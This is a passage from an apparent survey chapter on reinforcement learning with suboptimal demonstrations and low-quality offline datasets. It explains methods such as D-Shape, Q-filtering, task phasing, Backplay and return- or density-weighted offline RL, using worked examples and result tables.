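The most informative of these experiments varied the size of the share and how long it lasted. In *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL*, Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to push a box and to lift and roll a large tire. The demonstrations came from a planner that simulates many action sequences and picks the best. The researchers filled half of the replay buffer with these demonstrations and removed them once the agent succeeded in 10% of its attempts. Tire rolling, the hardest task, failed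 when the initial share was below half. The share had almost no effect on the other tasks.

How long the data stayed mattered more. When the researchers kept it past a success rate of about 25%, learning slowed sharply on every task except simple reaching. On box pushing, agents that lost the data at a 50% success rate immediately began improving quickly again, while those that kept it permanently continued to improve slowly. On the two tire tasks, agents that kept the data until 50% or later did not finish learning within the time limit. Schuck and colleagues think the planner's data differs too much from the agent's behavior by then to help it refine its strategy.

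A fixed ratio like R2D3's has to suit both an agent that has never succeeded and one that already outperforms the human demonstrators. Perhaps 1/256 did well in Hard-Eight because it gave the agent enough demonstrations to get started without slowing it down later, though Gulcehre and colleagues did not try changing the ratio during training.

When the data was removed early, the robots completed the tasks faster than the planner had, in some cases by more than 50%. But Schuck and colleagues expect such agents to improve on the demonstrated strategy rather than find a fundamentally different one, because the agents' first successes all come from the planner's data.

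## Suboptimal demonstrations and the methods that let an agent surpass them

In experiments by Schuck and colleagues, robots improved fastest after the researchers removed the planner's data. Demonstrations hold an agent back more when its training objective also rewards copying them. If the demonstrator made mistakes, copying well conflicts with earning reward, and the policy that best balances the two may not have the highest return.

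### How a permanent imitation term changes the best policy

Suppose a demonstrator always took route A, which returns 1, and the agent has since learned route B, which returns 10. The training objective subtracts a penalty λ from the return of every episode in which the agent leaves the demonstrated route. Route A is still worth 1, but route B is worth 10 − λ, so A becomes the better choice when λ exceeds 9. With λ = 12, route B is worth −2, and a perfectly trained agent always takes route A. More experience would not change this, because the agent has already learned what both routes return.

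Designers often apply the penalty at every step instead. If route B takes 20 steps, all of them off the demonstrated route, the agent's choice changes at a weight of only 9/20 = 0.45 per step. At that weight, an improvement that leaves the demonstration for a single step would be penalized by 0.45. A permanent penalty therefore most strongly discourages improvements that lie far from what the demonstrator did.

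In this example, the penalty does no harm when its weight is below the threshold. With continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies, any positive weight pulls the agent away from the best action. Suppose the best force is 1 and the demonstrator used 0. If the lost reward is the squared distance from the best force, and the imitation penalty is λ times the squared distance from the demonstrator's force, their sum is smallest at a force of 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 at λ = 0.1 and 0.5 at λ = 1.

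*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. At the best policy for the task, a tiny change in behaviour has almost no effect on the return. But a tiny change toward an imperfect demonstrator reduces the imitation penalty by more than it lowers the return, so an agent that optimizes the return and the penalty together moves away from the best policy. With a perfect demonstrator, the best policy also minimizes the penalty, so the problem disappears.

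A designer can shrink the weight during training, but then has to decide how fast. Lowering the share of demonstrations in each batch, as R2D3 did, doesn't remove the conflict either if the agent still has to imitate them.

### Guidance that cancels out

Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, avoid the conflict with potential-based reward shaping. This technique gives every state a number φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

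F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the potential works like height on a hill. The agent gains reward for every metre it climbs and loses the same amount for every metre it descends, so the total extra reward over an episode depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, every complete episode from the same start receives the same extra reward. In the two-route example, shaping might add 3 to both routes, making them worth 4 and 13 instead of 1 and 10. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards of this form never change the best policy, and that no other form guarantees this in general.

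The extra reward still speeds up learning because it arrives immediately, so an agent can learn which moves raise the potential long before it first reaches the goal.

D-Shape needs a single demonstration, recorded as a sequence of states without actions. At each step, the agent's goal is the demonstrator's state one step later, and the policy receives both this goal and the agent's own state. The potential is the negative of the distance between the agent's state and its goal. If the agent starts a step four squares from its goal and ends the step three squares from the next goal, it earns 1. If it ends five squares from the next goal, it loses 1.

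Wang and colleagues also use hindsight experience replay, which treats a state the agent reached as though it had been the goal. D-Shape stores three extra copies of each step, with goals taken from states the agent visited in the same episode. It recalculates the shaping reward for these new goals but leaves the task reward unchanged. This gives the agent plenty of practice at reaching goals, even in episodes where it never matched the demonstrator.

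The task reward does not depend on the goal, so the best actions in a state are the same whichever goal the agent receives. Wang and colleagues prove that a fully trained agent acts optimally even when its goals come from a bad demonstration. The proof requires each goal to depend only on the previous state, goal and action, a condition their program meets approximately.

### D-Shape with worse and worse demonstrations

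Wang and colleagues tested the method on 10×10, 20×20 and 30×30 grids. The agent starts in one corner and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the opposite corner or 500 steps have passed. It uses Q-learning with a table of estimates instead of a neural network.

Each grid had four demonstrations. The optimal one follows two edges of the grid to the goal. The good, medium and worst ones stop 2, 4 and 6 squares short of the goal on the two smaller grids, and 4, 8 and 12 squares short on the largest. An agent that copied any of the three incomplete demonstrations exactly and then stood still would lose a point per step until time ran out.

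D-Shape converged to the best possible return with all four demonstrations on every grid, in results averaged over 30 runs. Poorer demonstrations slowed it somewhat. With the optimal demonstration, it learned faster than each of four baselines:

- plain Q-learning, which ignores the demonstration
- an older shaping method that rewards similarity to any demonstrated state
- a method that adds the demonstrator's state to the agent's input but offers no reward for reaching it
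- Q-learning with an ordinary penalty proportional to the agent's distance from the demonstrator

Wang and colleagues tested only the last of these baselines with the worse demonstrations as well. With a weight of 1, it also reached the best return every time, though more slowly and with more variation between runs. It still reached the best return in a test with a weight of 20, but at 25 it moved away from it.

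A rough calculation shows why the penalty did so little harm at first. On the smallest grid, the worst demonstration takes 12 steps and stops 6 squares short of the goal. Suppose the demonstrator is treated as staying there. An agent that waits beside it loses 1 point for each of the 488 remaining steps. An agent that walks on to the goal loses 6 points for its steps, plus the weight times 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 for its growing distance from the demonstrator. At a weight of 1, that penalty is only 15 points, compared with 488 for waiting. Waiting becomes the better choice only at a weight above about 32, which is the same order of magnitude as the weight at which training went wrong.

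The experiment therefore shows that D-Shape does not need a well-chosen weight, but the experiment is only a mild test of bad demonstrations. In other tests, D-Shape coped with demonstrators that stayed on each square for several steps, and it learned almost as fast when states were missing from the demonstration. Most of its advantage came from the shaping and the rest from the relabelled goals. Adding the goal to the agent's input without shaping or relabelling was no better than plain Q-learning.

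The grids have no obstacles and no second reward, and every demonstration heads toward the right corner for most of its length. If a demonstration instead led to some apples in the opposite direction, D-Shape would still leave the best policy unchanged, but the agent could fail to find it because shaping influences where it explores. After training with the optimal demonstration, the agent mostly followed the same two edges as the demonstrator, although many other routes were equally short. An agent that leaves a misleading demonstration is penalized immediately for each step away and recovers the lost reward only later. Until its value estimates account for that recovery, they underrate the better route.

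### Switching imitation off

Nair and colleagues train a robot arm with an ordinary imitation loss and a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action. They apply the loss to a demonstrated state only if the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the one the policy would take there. In the two-route example, a permanent imitation loss delayed the agent's return to B. With an accurate critic, this filter stops the imitation as soon as B becomes the better choice.

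Nair and colleagues tested the arm on stacking blocks, with 100 human demonstrations that included dropped blocks. With a reward only for a finished stack, the arm succeeded 99% of the time with both two and three blocks. A policy that only copied the demonstrations succeeded 65% of the time with two blocks and 1% with three. The arm learned to stack three blocks sooner with the filter than without it. On taller stacks, where the arm received a reward for each block, the filter gave mixed results. They suggest that the more frequent reward made the arm depend less on the demonstrations, so the flaws in the demonstrations mattered less.

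Removing the imitation loss caused a different trap. When the task was to stack four blocks with a reward for each, the arm placed one additional block and then stopped, because continuing risked knocking over the stack. The agent was stuck in its own mediocre policy, and the imitation loss helped it escape.

The filter depends on the critic's value estimates. Imitation stops too early if the critic overestimates the agent's own action, and continues too long if it underestimates a better one. These estimates are unreliable early in training, just when the agent most needs guidance. When the better route lies far from the demonstrated one, the critic has no data on it and will usually assign the demonstrator's action a higher value. The agent then has to discover the better route some other way before the filter can turn off imitation.

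Jing and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint. Their agent maximizes its return while keeping its behaviour within a tolerance d of the demonstrations. They measure the difference with a statistic that compares the states and actions in the agent's trajectories with those in the demonstrations. Inside the tolerance, only the reward affects the policy. If the policy is so far outside that no permitted update can bring it back, the agent temporarily ignores the reward and moves toward the demonstrations.

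A fixed tolerance can also limit an agent. If the agent may leave the demonstrated route in only 5% of episodes, it earns 1.45 on average instead of 10, even after it has mastered route B. Jing and colleagues therefore raise the tolerance by a small fraction after every round of training. At a fraction of 0.002, the tolerance doubles about every 350 rounds.

They tested the method on six simulated control tasks, giving each agent one mediocre demonstration and a sparse reward. It did about as well as the other methods on the easy tasks and much better on the hard ones. The table lists the scores for Ant, a four-legged robot, calculated with the task's original, more detailed reward.

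| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| The demonstration itself | 1,942 |
| Reward only | −2,333 |
| Imitation only | 968 |
| Cloning the demonstration, then reward | −5,377 |
| Reward with a fixed imitation penalty | −3,711 |
| Reward with a fading imitation penalty | −117 |
| Reward with a loosening constraint | 2,646 |

Only the constrained agent surpassed the demonstration. The agent with the fixed penalty scored lower than imitation alone and far below 1,942, roughly the score expected if the penalty had simply tied the agent to its demonstrator. Training was probably unstable, so the table shows that the constraint made learning more reliable, but it is weak evidence about whether the penalty shifted the optimum.

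In tests on HalfCheetah, a very loose fixed tolerance made the demonstration useless, and a very tight one lowered the final score. A growing tolerance did better than a fixed one, and its exact growth rate mattered little.

The method assumes that the best policy lies within the tolerance. Jing and colleagues prove that some finite tolerance always meets this condition, but it may be so large that the demonstrations provide no guidance. If the better route is far from the demonstrations, the agent has to wait until the tolerance has grown enough, and by then it may have settled on a mediocre policy. Inaccurate value estimates can still send the policy in the wrong direction once it is inside the tolerance, although they cannot turn the guidance on or off as they can with the filter.

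### Replacing the demonstrations or phasing them out

Another approach is to keep imitating but improve the demonstrations. *Self-Adaptive Imitation Learning*, by Zhu, Lin and colleagues, starts with one mediocre demonstration and adds the agent's own episodes to the demonstration buffer when their return is high enough. The threshold is the lowest of the five best returns in that buffer, so it rises as the agent improves. A discriminator like the one in the maze experiments of Gangwani, Liu and Peng rewards the agent for behaviour that is more common in the buffer than in its own past behaviour.

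The method uses the true reward only to rank whole episodes. At first, half of the training examples come from the demonstration buffer, but this share falls to zero once the agent matches the demonstrator. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots that received only a total score at the end of each episode. The table shows the agent's final score, with the score of its single demonstration in brackets.

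| Task | Best demonstration | Middle demonstration | Worst demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,661 (5,647) | 10,217 (3,599) | 9,264 (875) |
| Swimmer | 309 (121) | 367 (47) | 361 (34) |
| Hopper | 3,302 (1,481) | 3,814 (665) | 3,590 (283) |
| Walker | 5,869 (1,675) | 4,819 (485) | 4,575 (256) |

Even the worst demonstrations barely lowered the final scores on HalfCheetah, and on Swimmer and Hopper the agents with worse demonstrations did slightly better. When Zhu and colleagues stopped the agent from adding its own episodes, its score never exceeded the demonstrator's. This is strong evidence that replacing the demonstrations with the agent's own episodes lets it surpass the demonstrator on these tasks.

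But the tasks suit the method well. A robot that runs slightly faster earns a slightly higher score, so an accidental improvement can enter the buffer and become the next target. In *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues assume that the demonstrator does better than a random policy. To escape a distractor, the agent must also sometimes produce a better episode by varying what it already does. If the better route is far away and gives no reward until its end, attempts at it score worse than the demonstration and never enter the buffer. The critic learns from the discriminator's rewards, so errors in estimating the sparse task reward matter less, but an episode that scores well by luck can still become a target.

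*Task Phasing* (Bajaj, Sharon and Stone, 2022) instead removes the demonstrator's influence in stages, as a number β rises from 0 to 1. In temporal phasing, the agent controls each step with probability β and the demonstrator controls the rest. In reward phasing, the agent always has control and receives the true reward plus (1 − β) times a guiding reward inferred from the demonstrations. Bajaj and colleagues prove that the true return never falls as the guiding reward fades, provided the agent finds the best policy at every stage, which an agent stuck on a mediocre policy fails to do.

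A gradual change in β can cause a sudden change in the best policy. In one of their examples, the demonstrator goes right at the first junction, although going left would earn 1 more. The guiding reward adds 2 for going right, so right stays the better choice until β reaches 0.5, when the remaining guidance is worth 1. Beyond that point, the agent should always go left, but it has just learned never to do so. With temporal phasing, the best first move changes at the same point for a different reason. The demonstrator would make a bad second move on the left, so going left is better only when the agent is likely to control that move.

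Bajaj and colleagues address this with an entropy bonus like A2C's. With a bonus of weight 1 and a single choice between left and right, the agent would go left 27% of the time at the start, 50% at β = 0.5 and 73% at the end. It never stops trying the left-hand route, but 73% is still not optimal, so the bonus also has to fade.

The two forms of phasing succeeded on different tasks. In a capture-the-flag game between tanks, temporal phasing was the only method that beat the demonstrator. Reward phasing learned to steal the enemy's flag about five times per episode but then got stuck. When a simulated arm had to carry a block or slide it to a target, reward phasing beat the demonstrator, while temporal phasing still left the demonstrator in control about half the time. A single wrong move by the agent, such as opening the gripper, could ruin an attempt.

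Bajaj and colleagues also ran the methods of Nair and of Zhu on the same three tasks, and the better form of phasing beat both on each task. Zhu's method did worse than the demonstrator on the two arm tasks. That fits the concern about tasks where an agent cannot improve through small variations, although each result comes from only three runs.

Reward phasing assumes that the guiding reward does not lead to a dead end, and temporal phasing assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Neither uses a value estimate to decide when to end the guidance. Temporal phasing raises β only after the agent's average performance passes a threshold. If the better route is far from the demonstrations, temporal phasing has an advantage because the demonstrator can still act in unfamiliar states the agent reaches. None of these methods estimates how competent the demonstrator was, although some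 mathematical models of learning from past data do.

### Starting partway along a demonstration

A demonstration can also help an agent that never copies it. Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Backplay*, train an agent much as Go-Explore does in its second phase, moving the starting point back in stages from the end of a demonstration to the true start. The agent learns only from reward and needs only the demonstrated states, so its objective doesn't tie it to the demonstrator's actions. Under simplifying assumptions, Resnick and colleagues show that the savings in training grow exponentially with the distance to the goal.

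The agents trained on 100 mazes of 24 by 24 squares. The demonstrations were either shortest paths or paths 5 or 10 steps longer.

| Demonstration | Mazes solved by a shortest path | Mazes solved within 5 steps of it | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 31% | 100% | 0.64 |
| 5 steps longer | 37% | 94% | 7.94 |
| 10 steps longer | 54% | 99% | 0.37 |

An agent that always began at the start of the maze learned nothing useful. With the most wasteful demonstrations, the Backplay agent's paths averaged only 0.37 steps longer than the shortest possible, compared with 10 for the demonstrator's. Worse demonstrations did not make the agent better, however. Resnick and colleagues used demonstrations of the same length in all three groups, so the mazes with the most wasteful demonstrations had the shortest solutions and were probably the easiest.

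A cloned policy trained on the same paths reproduced them perfectly, but every attempt to improve it with reward failed. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the clone had learned nothing about squares off the demonstrated path. Nair and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did not improve a cloned policy for stacking blocks, whose success rate stayed at 65% for two blocks and 1% for three. They blame the critic, which cloning does not train and whose meaningless estimates destroyed the cloned skill almost immediately. Training the critic on stored data first did not help, because that data did not include the policy's own attempts. A Backplay agent learns its policy and its value estimates together, and it learns about the squares around the path as it makes mistakes.

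Resnick and colleagues also tested Backplay in Pommerman, a game in which four players try to blow one another up. The agent played against three copies of a competition-winning program, which also supplied the demonstrations. Starting from the winner's positions, the agent learned to beat its opponents, while agents that began every game at the start or at random points in the demonstration learned little. On ten new maps it won 416 of 1,000 games, compared with the roughly 250 expected if all four players were equal. It also learned to throw bombs, which the demonstrator never did. The agent still learned to win when it started from the positions of the player who finished second, though results varied more between runs.

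Like the basic version of Go-Explore, Backplay requires an environment that can start from any chosen state. It also concentrates early training around the demonstrated path. Resnick and colleagues describe a maze in which the demonstration enters a large basin, while a better route leaves from near the start. They expect ordinary reinforcement learning to do better there because an agent that always begins at the start has more chances to find the better route.

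Nair and colleagues found that starting episodes from demonstrated states can also make the critic's value estimates unrealistically high, because these states are closer to the reward than those the robot would reach on its own. In their experiments, starting from demonstrated states raised the success rate with six blocks from 4% to 32%, though that comparison used a single run of each method. With three blocks, where the robot didn't get stuck without these starts, they lowered the success rate from 99% to 89%.

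## Fixed datasets made mostly of low-return trajectories

A Backplay agent can leave the demonstrated path and soon find out whether that was a mistake, but an offline reinforcement-learning agent has to learn a policy without acting in the environment. It learns from a fixed dataset of trajectories, such as driving logs or recordings of a robot.

A discovery failure cannot be corrected with a fixed dataset. If the dataset does not show the end of route B, no algorithm can learn what is there. But a weighting failure is easier to study offline than online, because researchers can change how the algorithm uses the data while the data stay the same.

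### Why offline algorithms stay near the data

The behaviour policy is the policy that produced a dataset. It is often a mixture, for example of one very good driver and fifty average ones. Most offline algorithms train a critic on this data. The critic's estimates are based on observed outcomes for actions that appear in the data, but *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they are guesses for other actions.

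The critic's errors do a lot of damage because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, all worth 0, and the critic's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The chance that at least one is estimated at 1 is 1 − 0.5^10, or more than 99.9%, and the policy will choose it. An online agent would try the action, get 0 and correct the estimate, but an offline agent keeps the error. The error also spreads, because the critic bases each state's value partly on its estimates for the next state. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives this as the reason for keeping policies near the data.

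Three widely used algorithms do this in different ways. TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's estimates for actions that are rare in the data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never uses estimates for unrecorded actions, and trains its policy to imitate the recorded ones, with more weight on those the critic rates highly. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this caution to the assumption that the policy will be used without further learning, so an agent that can keep practising needs less of it.

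Staying near the data works well when the data are good, but it keeps the algorithm near poor behaviour when they are mostly poor. In the earlier example, the best force is 1 and the imitation penalty has weight 1. If 95% of the recorded forces are 0 and 5% are 1, the algorithm settles on a force of 0.525, even with a perfect critic. If the percentages were reversed, it would settle on 0.975.

### How much better the best trajectories are

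Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, call this problem anchoring. They argue that it does the most harm when a few trajectories in a dataset have returns far above the average, and they measure this with the positive-sided variance of the returns. To compute it, they take the amount by which each trajectory's return exceeds the dataset's average, counting zero if it falls short, then square these amounts and average them.

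Suppose a share p of the trajectories come from an expert and return 1, while the rest come from a novice and return 0. The average return is p, so each expert return exceeds it by 1 − p, and the positive-sided variance is p(1 − p)². This is zero when all the trajectories come from the novice or all come from the expert, and largest at p = 1/3, where it is about 0.148.

Ordinary variance, p(1 − p), is 0.09 for a dataset with 10% expert trajectories and for one with 90%. The positive-sided variance is 0.081 for the first and 0.009 for the second. It makes sense that the second is lower, because a policy that copied that dataset would already do well.

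Positive-sided variance can also be small when there is a lot to gain. It is about 0.01 when 1% of the trajectories are expert, almost the same as when 90% are. In the earlier buffer of 9,990 trips down route A and 10 down route B, it is 0.001 with returns rescaled to between 0 and 1, even though an agent that copied the buffer would almost never choose B. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at average return. Among datasets with similarly low averages, their method improved results more when positive-sided variance was higher.

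### Weighting trajectories by return

One possible fix is to loosen the constraint that keeps the policy near the data. Hong and colleagues instead change the data. If the algorithm draws a trajectory twice as often, it trains as though the behaviour policy had produced that trajectory twice as often. In a deterministic environment, the average return of this imaginary behaviour policy is the weighted average of the returns in the dataset.

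Maximizing that average would put all the weight on the single best trajectory. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues add a reward for spreading the weight out, whose strength is set by a temperature α. The best weights are then

w ∝ e^(G/α)

where G is the trajectory's return, rescaled so that the worst in the dataset is 0 and the best is 1. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the best trajectories, and a high one makes the weights nearly equal. Hong and colleagues used α = 0.2 with CQL and 0.1 with IQL and TD3+BC.

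The table shows the effect on a small dataset of 100 trajectories of equal length.

| Trajectories | Return | Share of training, equal weights | Share at α = 0.2 | Share at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 95% | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4% | 16.7% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 50.8% | 97.0% |
| Average return | | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

At α = 0.1, the algorithm trains almost entirely on one trajectory, so any oddity in that trajectory will affect the policy. Hong and colleagues show that the weighted average is a reliable estimate only if the weight isn't too concentrated in a few trajectories. Their error bound depends on the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, the effective size of this dataset is about four trajectories at α = 0.2 and one at α = 0.1.

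In the buffer with 10 trips down B, weighting by plain return gave B only about 1% of training. Exponential weights raise that to 13% at α = 0.2 and 96% at α = 0.1.

The weight applies to every step of a trajectory, so a long trajectory also counts for more than a short one with the same return. In a robot dataset described in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), only a small fraction of the episodes had high returns, but they were so long that they made up about 30% of the steps.

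Return weighting has a flaw when episodes start in different places, since a clumsy robot that starts next to its goal may get a higher return than a skilled one that starts far away. The second version, advantage weighting, replaces G with G − V(s₀), where V(s₀) is the average return that the behaviour policy would get from that starting state. Hong and colleagues estimate V(s₀) by fitting a linear regression to the starting states and returns in the dataset.

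### Results on 62 datasets

Hong and colleagues tested both versions on data from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning. They built 32 mixed datasets for four simulated robots by combining data from a random policy with 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% good data. The good data came from either an expert policy or a "medium" one that performs a third as well. They also used 30 regular datasets from the benchmark. The table shows results for Walker with 10% expert data, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

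| Algorithm | Equal weights | Top 10% of trajectories only | Return weighting | Advantage weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| CQL | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| IQL | 0.66 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| TD3+BC | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 1.10 |

With equal weights, three of the four algorithms learned almost nothing from data that included many expert steps. Plain imitation scored 1.08 with advantage weighting, the same as imitation trained only on expert data. The researchers added no information to the dataset, so this is strong evidence that the equal weighting caused the poor results. It hurt IQL less, probably because IQL already gives more weight to better actions.

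Keeping only the top 10% of trajectories failed here, probably because of differences in episode length. A robot that moves at random soon falls over, so its episodes are short, and high-return episodes that make up 10% of the data can be far less than 10% of the trajectories. The top 10% of trajectories then consists mostly of random episodes. On HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end in a fall, the same filter raised the score of plain imitation from 0.02 to 0.77, about the same as return weighting.

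Reweighting alone can't make up for too little good data. With only 1% expert data on Walker, imitation scored 0.02 even with advantage weighting. CQL, which can also learn from the non-expert steps, scored 0.57 with advantage weighting and 0.03 with equal weights.

Across all 62 datasets, advantage weighting beat equal weights on 58 with plain imitation, 50 with CQL and 48 with IQL. These counts overstate the benefit, because some of the wins are too small to show up in two decimal places. On the 30 regular datasets, reweighting and equal weights did about equally well overall.

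In some cases reweighting gave no gain or did harm:

- With data from a purely random policy, CQL on HalfCheetah fell from 0.23 to 0.17.
- With data from a medium policy, CQL on Hopper scored 0.74 with equal weights and 0.71 with advantage weighting.
- With Walker data recorded while an agent was still learning, IQL fell from 0.69 to 0.47 with advantage weighting and to 0.37 with return weighting.

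The first two datasets each come from a single policy, so few of their trajectories are much better than the rest. Rescaling the returns may also hurt there, because it stretches even a narrow range to run from 0 to 1. At α = 0.1, the best trajectory can then get 22,000 times the weight of the worst when the difference between them is mostly luck. The third dataset covers many levels of skill, and reducing the weight of its poorer episodes loses information about states that the better ones never visit. Hong and colleagues found that raising a dataset's average return improves results only up to a point, and suspect that beyond it the data cover too few states and actions.

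### A sure 0.6 against a coin flip

Return weighting assumes that high returns come from good decisions. Hong and colleagues give an example where this is false. One action always returns 0.6. The other is a coin flip that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 0.5. If the algorithm trains only on trajectories with a return above 0.8, it sees only winning flips. A policy that copies them will always flip the coin and average 0.5, less than the 0.6 it could get from the other action.

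Exponential weights give nearly the same result. Suppose the dataset has 100 tries of each action, and exactly half of the flips win. At α = 0.1, each win has a weight of about 22,000, each sure return of 0.6 has a weight of about 400, and each loss has a weight of 1. The coin flip gets 96% of the total weight. The weighted data have an average return of 0.99, but a policy that copies them earns about 0.50, compared with 0.55 for copying the original data. At α = 0.2, the coin flip gets 79% of the weight and the policy earns 0.52.

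Advantage weighting doesn't help, because every episode starts in the same state, and subtracting the same number from every return leaves the weights unchanged. A critic that accurately fits the reweighted data doesn't help either. Wins outweigh losses 22,000 to 1 in that data, so the critic would estimate the value of the coin flip at almost 1. Equal weights would give the correct value of 0.5.

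Hong and colleagues also added randomness to three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, by replacing 10% of the agent's actions with random ones. With CQL, both kinds of weighting still did better than equal weights. But this is a mild test, because the noise affects good and bad policies alike and a high return still mostly indicates good actions. The coin flip is harder because the action with the best possible outcome has the lower average return.

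One way to detect a gamble is to measure how much its returns vary. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) finds that when a dataset mixes behaviours with different returns, variance separates reliable actions from unreliable ones. The coin flip has a variance of 0.25, while the guaranteed 0.6 has none. But a sufficiently variance-averse agent would also reject a flip that returns 2 or 0, even though its average of 1 makes it the better choice.

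### Weighting individual steps

Even in a deterministic environment, giving a whole trajectory one weight can be too crude, because a poor trajectory may contain a good stretch. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) therefore weight each recorded state-action pair separately.

They train a network to choose weights that make the average of weight times reward as large as possible. By itself, this would put all the weight on the steps that earn a reward. In a maze, that is only the last step into the goal, which doesn't help an agent find the way there. They therefore add a penalty based on the fact that an agent can leave a state only as often as it enters it. The penalty is the squared difference between the weight of each step and the weight of the state it leads to. A large weight on the last step therefore raises the weight of the state before the goal, then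 the weight of the step that leads to that state, and so on back along the route. A third term keeps the weights from concentrating on a few rare steps.

The method is called density-ratio weighting because each weight is the ratio of how often a step would appear in the better dataset to how often it appears in the real one. It doesn't need complete trajectories, which trajectory weighting needs to calculate returns.

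One example is a four-room maze with a dataset of 1,000 trajectories, none of which follows the best route. Trajectory weighting and filtering therefore could not produce data that looked like the best policy's, but density weighting came close by combining good steps from different trajectories.

Hong, Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 72 datasets: the 32 mixed ones, 32 made of short segments that start from many different positions, and eight small ones. On the mixed datasets, density weighting beat equal weights but not trajectory weighting. A combination of the two, in which the density weights start training on trajectory-weighted samples, worked best with CQL.

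The segments were much harder, because a segment's return depends partly on where it begins. The table shows CQL's scores with 10% good data, where 100 is the expert's level. The last column gives its scores with the combination.

| Robot and source of the good data | Equal weights | Top trajectories only | Advantage weighting | Density weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, expert | 23.4 | 58.1 | 76.5 | 113.7 |
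| HalfCheetah, expert | 24.1 | 20.3 | 39.5 | 16.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 5.4 | 24.5 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Walker, expert | 1.7 | 49.9 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Ant, medium | 78.0 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 95.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.7 | 44.9 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 7.2 | 68.8 | 7.9 | 65.3 |
| Walker, medium | 0.6 | 57.8 | 24.7 | 75.5 |

Density weighting has the highest average score, at 59, compared with 52 for filtering, 44 for advantage weighting and 23 for equal weights. But its high average doesn't guarantee a good score on any single dataset. With expert data, it did worse than equal weights on HalfCheetah and failed completely on Walker, where filtering reached 50. Each score is an average of only three runs.

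The second study also shows that one of the earlier gains came from a weak baseline. In the 2023 trajectory-weighting experiments on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, advantage weighting raised IQL's score on one medium-sized maze from 3 to 41 out of 100. Hong, Kumar and colleagues ran the official version of IQL on the same dataset, and it scored 72 with equal weights, about 64 with density weighting alone, and only 22 with advantage weighting. Many of the trajectories that miss the goal probably contain useful parts of the route, and advantage weighting nearly removes them.

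Hong, Kumar and colleagues also tried loosening the constraint without reweighting the data, which often worked worse than density weighting. A looser constraint lets the policy move away from all the recorded actions, including the good ones, toward actions for which the critic's estimates are unreliable. Reweighting keeps the policy close to recorded actions but changes which ones influence it most.

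The researchers compared reweighting the whole training objective with reweighting only the constraint on two datasets. Reweighting everything scored slightly higher (64.9 versus 57.1 on Hopper, and 8.2 versus 1.4 on Walker). These robots have almost no randomness, so the comparison does not test the coin-flip problem, where an unweighted critic would have an advantage. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for their method.

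### Other ways to use uneven data

Some methods change the constraint itself. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) reweights the data so that the policy only has to choose actions that appear in the dataset, however rare they are. It does this because recorded behaviour is often varied in some states and nearly the same every time in others, so a constraint of equal strength everywhere suits neither. In the two-route example, 10 trips down B would be enough to permit B. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts the constraint's strength automatically, because the best strength differs between datasets.

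Return weighting also needs rewards, which recordings of robots often lack. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) instead weights the data by a learned score of how well the recorded actions explain what the robot observed next, compared with a pool of alternative observations. Hesitant or clumsy demonstrations tend to have less distinctive results, so they get less weight. A skilled action whose effect is hard to see could also get less weight.

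In imitation learning, *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) proves that weighting all the data equally makes a robot focus too much on the most common behaviours. It finds that automatic reweighting can help, but the best scheme depends on the dataset. A rare behaviour may be the best one or a mistake, and the two are hard to distinguish without rewards.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) applies exponential weights to stored runs of language-model agents. It compares each run with others on the same task, much as advantage weighting corrects for the starting state. Suppose agents check their work mostly on hard tasks, where returns are low. Checking will then be associated with low returns overall, even if it improves the results on every task. Comparing runs within each task correctly gives checking more weight.

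All these weights only change how much each recorded action counts. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) points out that because a policy like IQL's learns only from recorded actions, it avoids bad unrecorded actions but also misses the best action if nobody recorded it. *FaST* (2026) therefore trains a model of the data and uses it to generate new actions with higher estimated returns. But nobody has tried those actions, so the estimates can't be checked against the dataset.

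## Starting online learning from an offline dataset or policy

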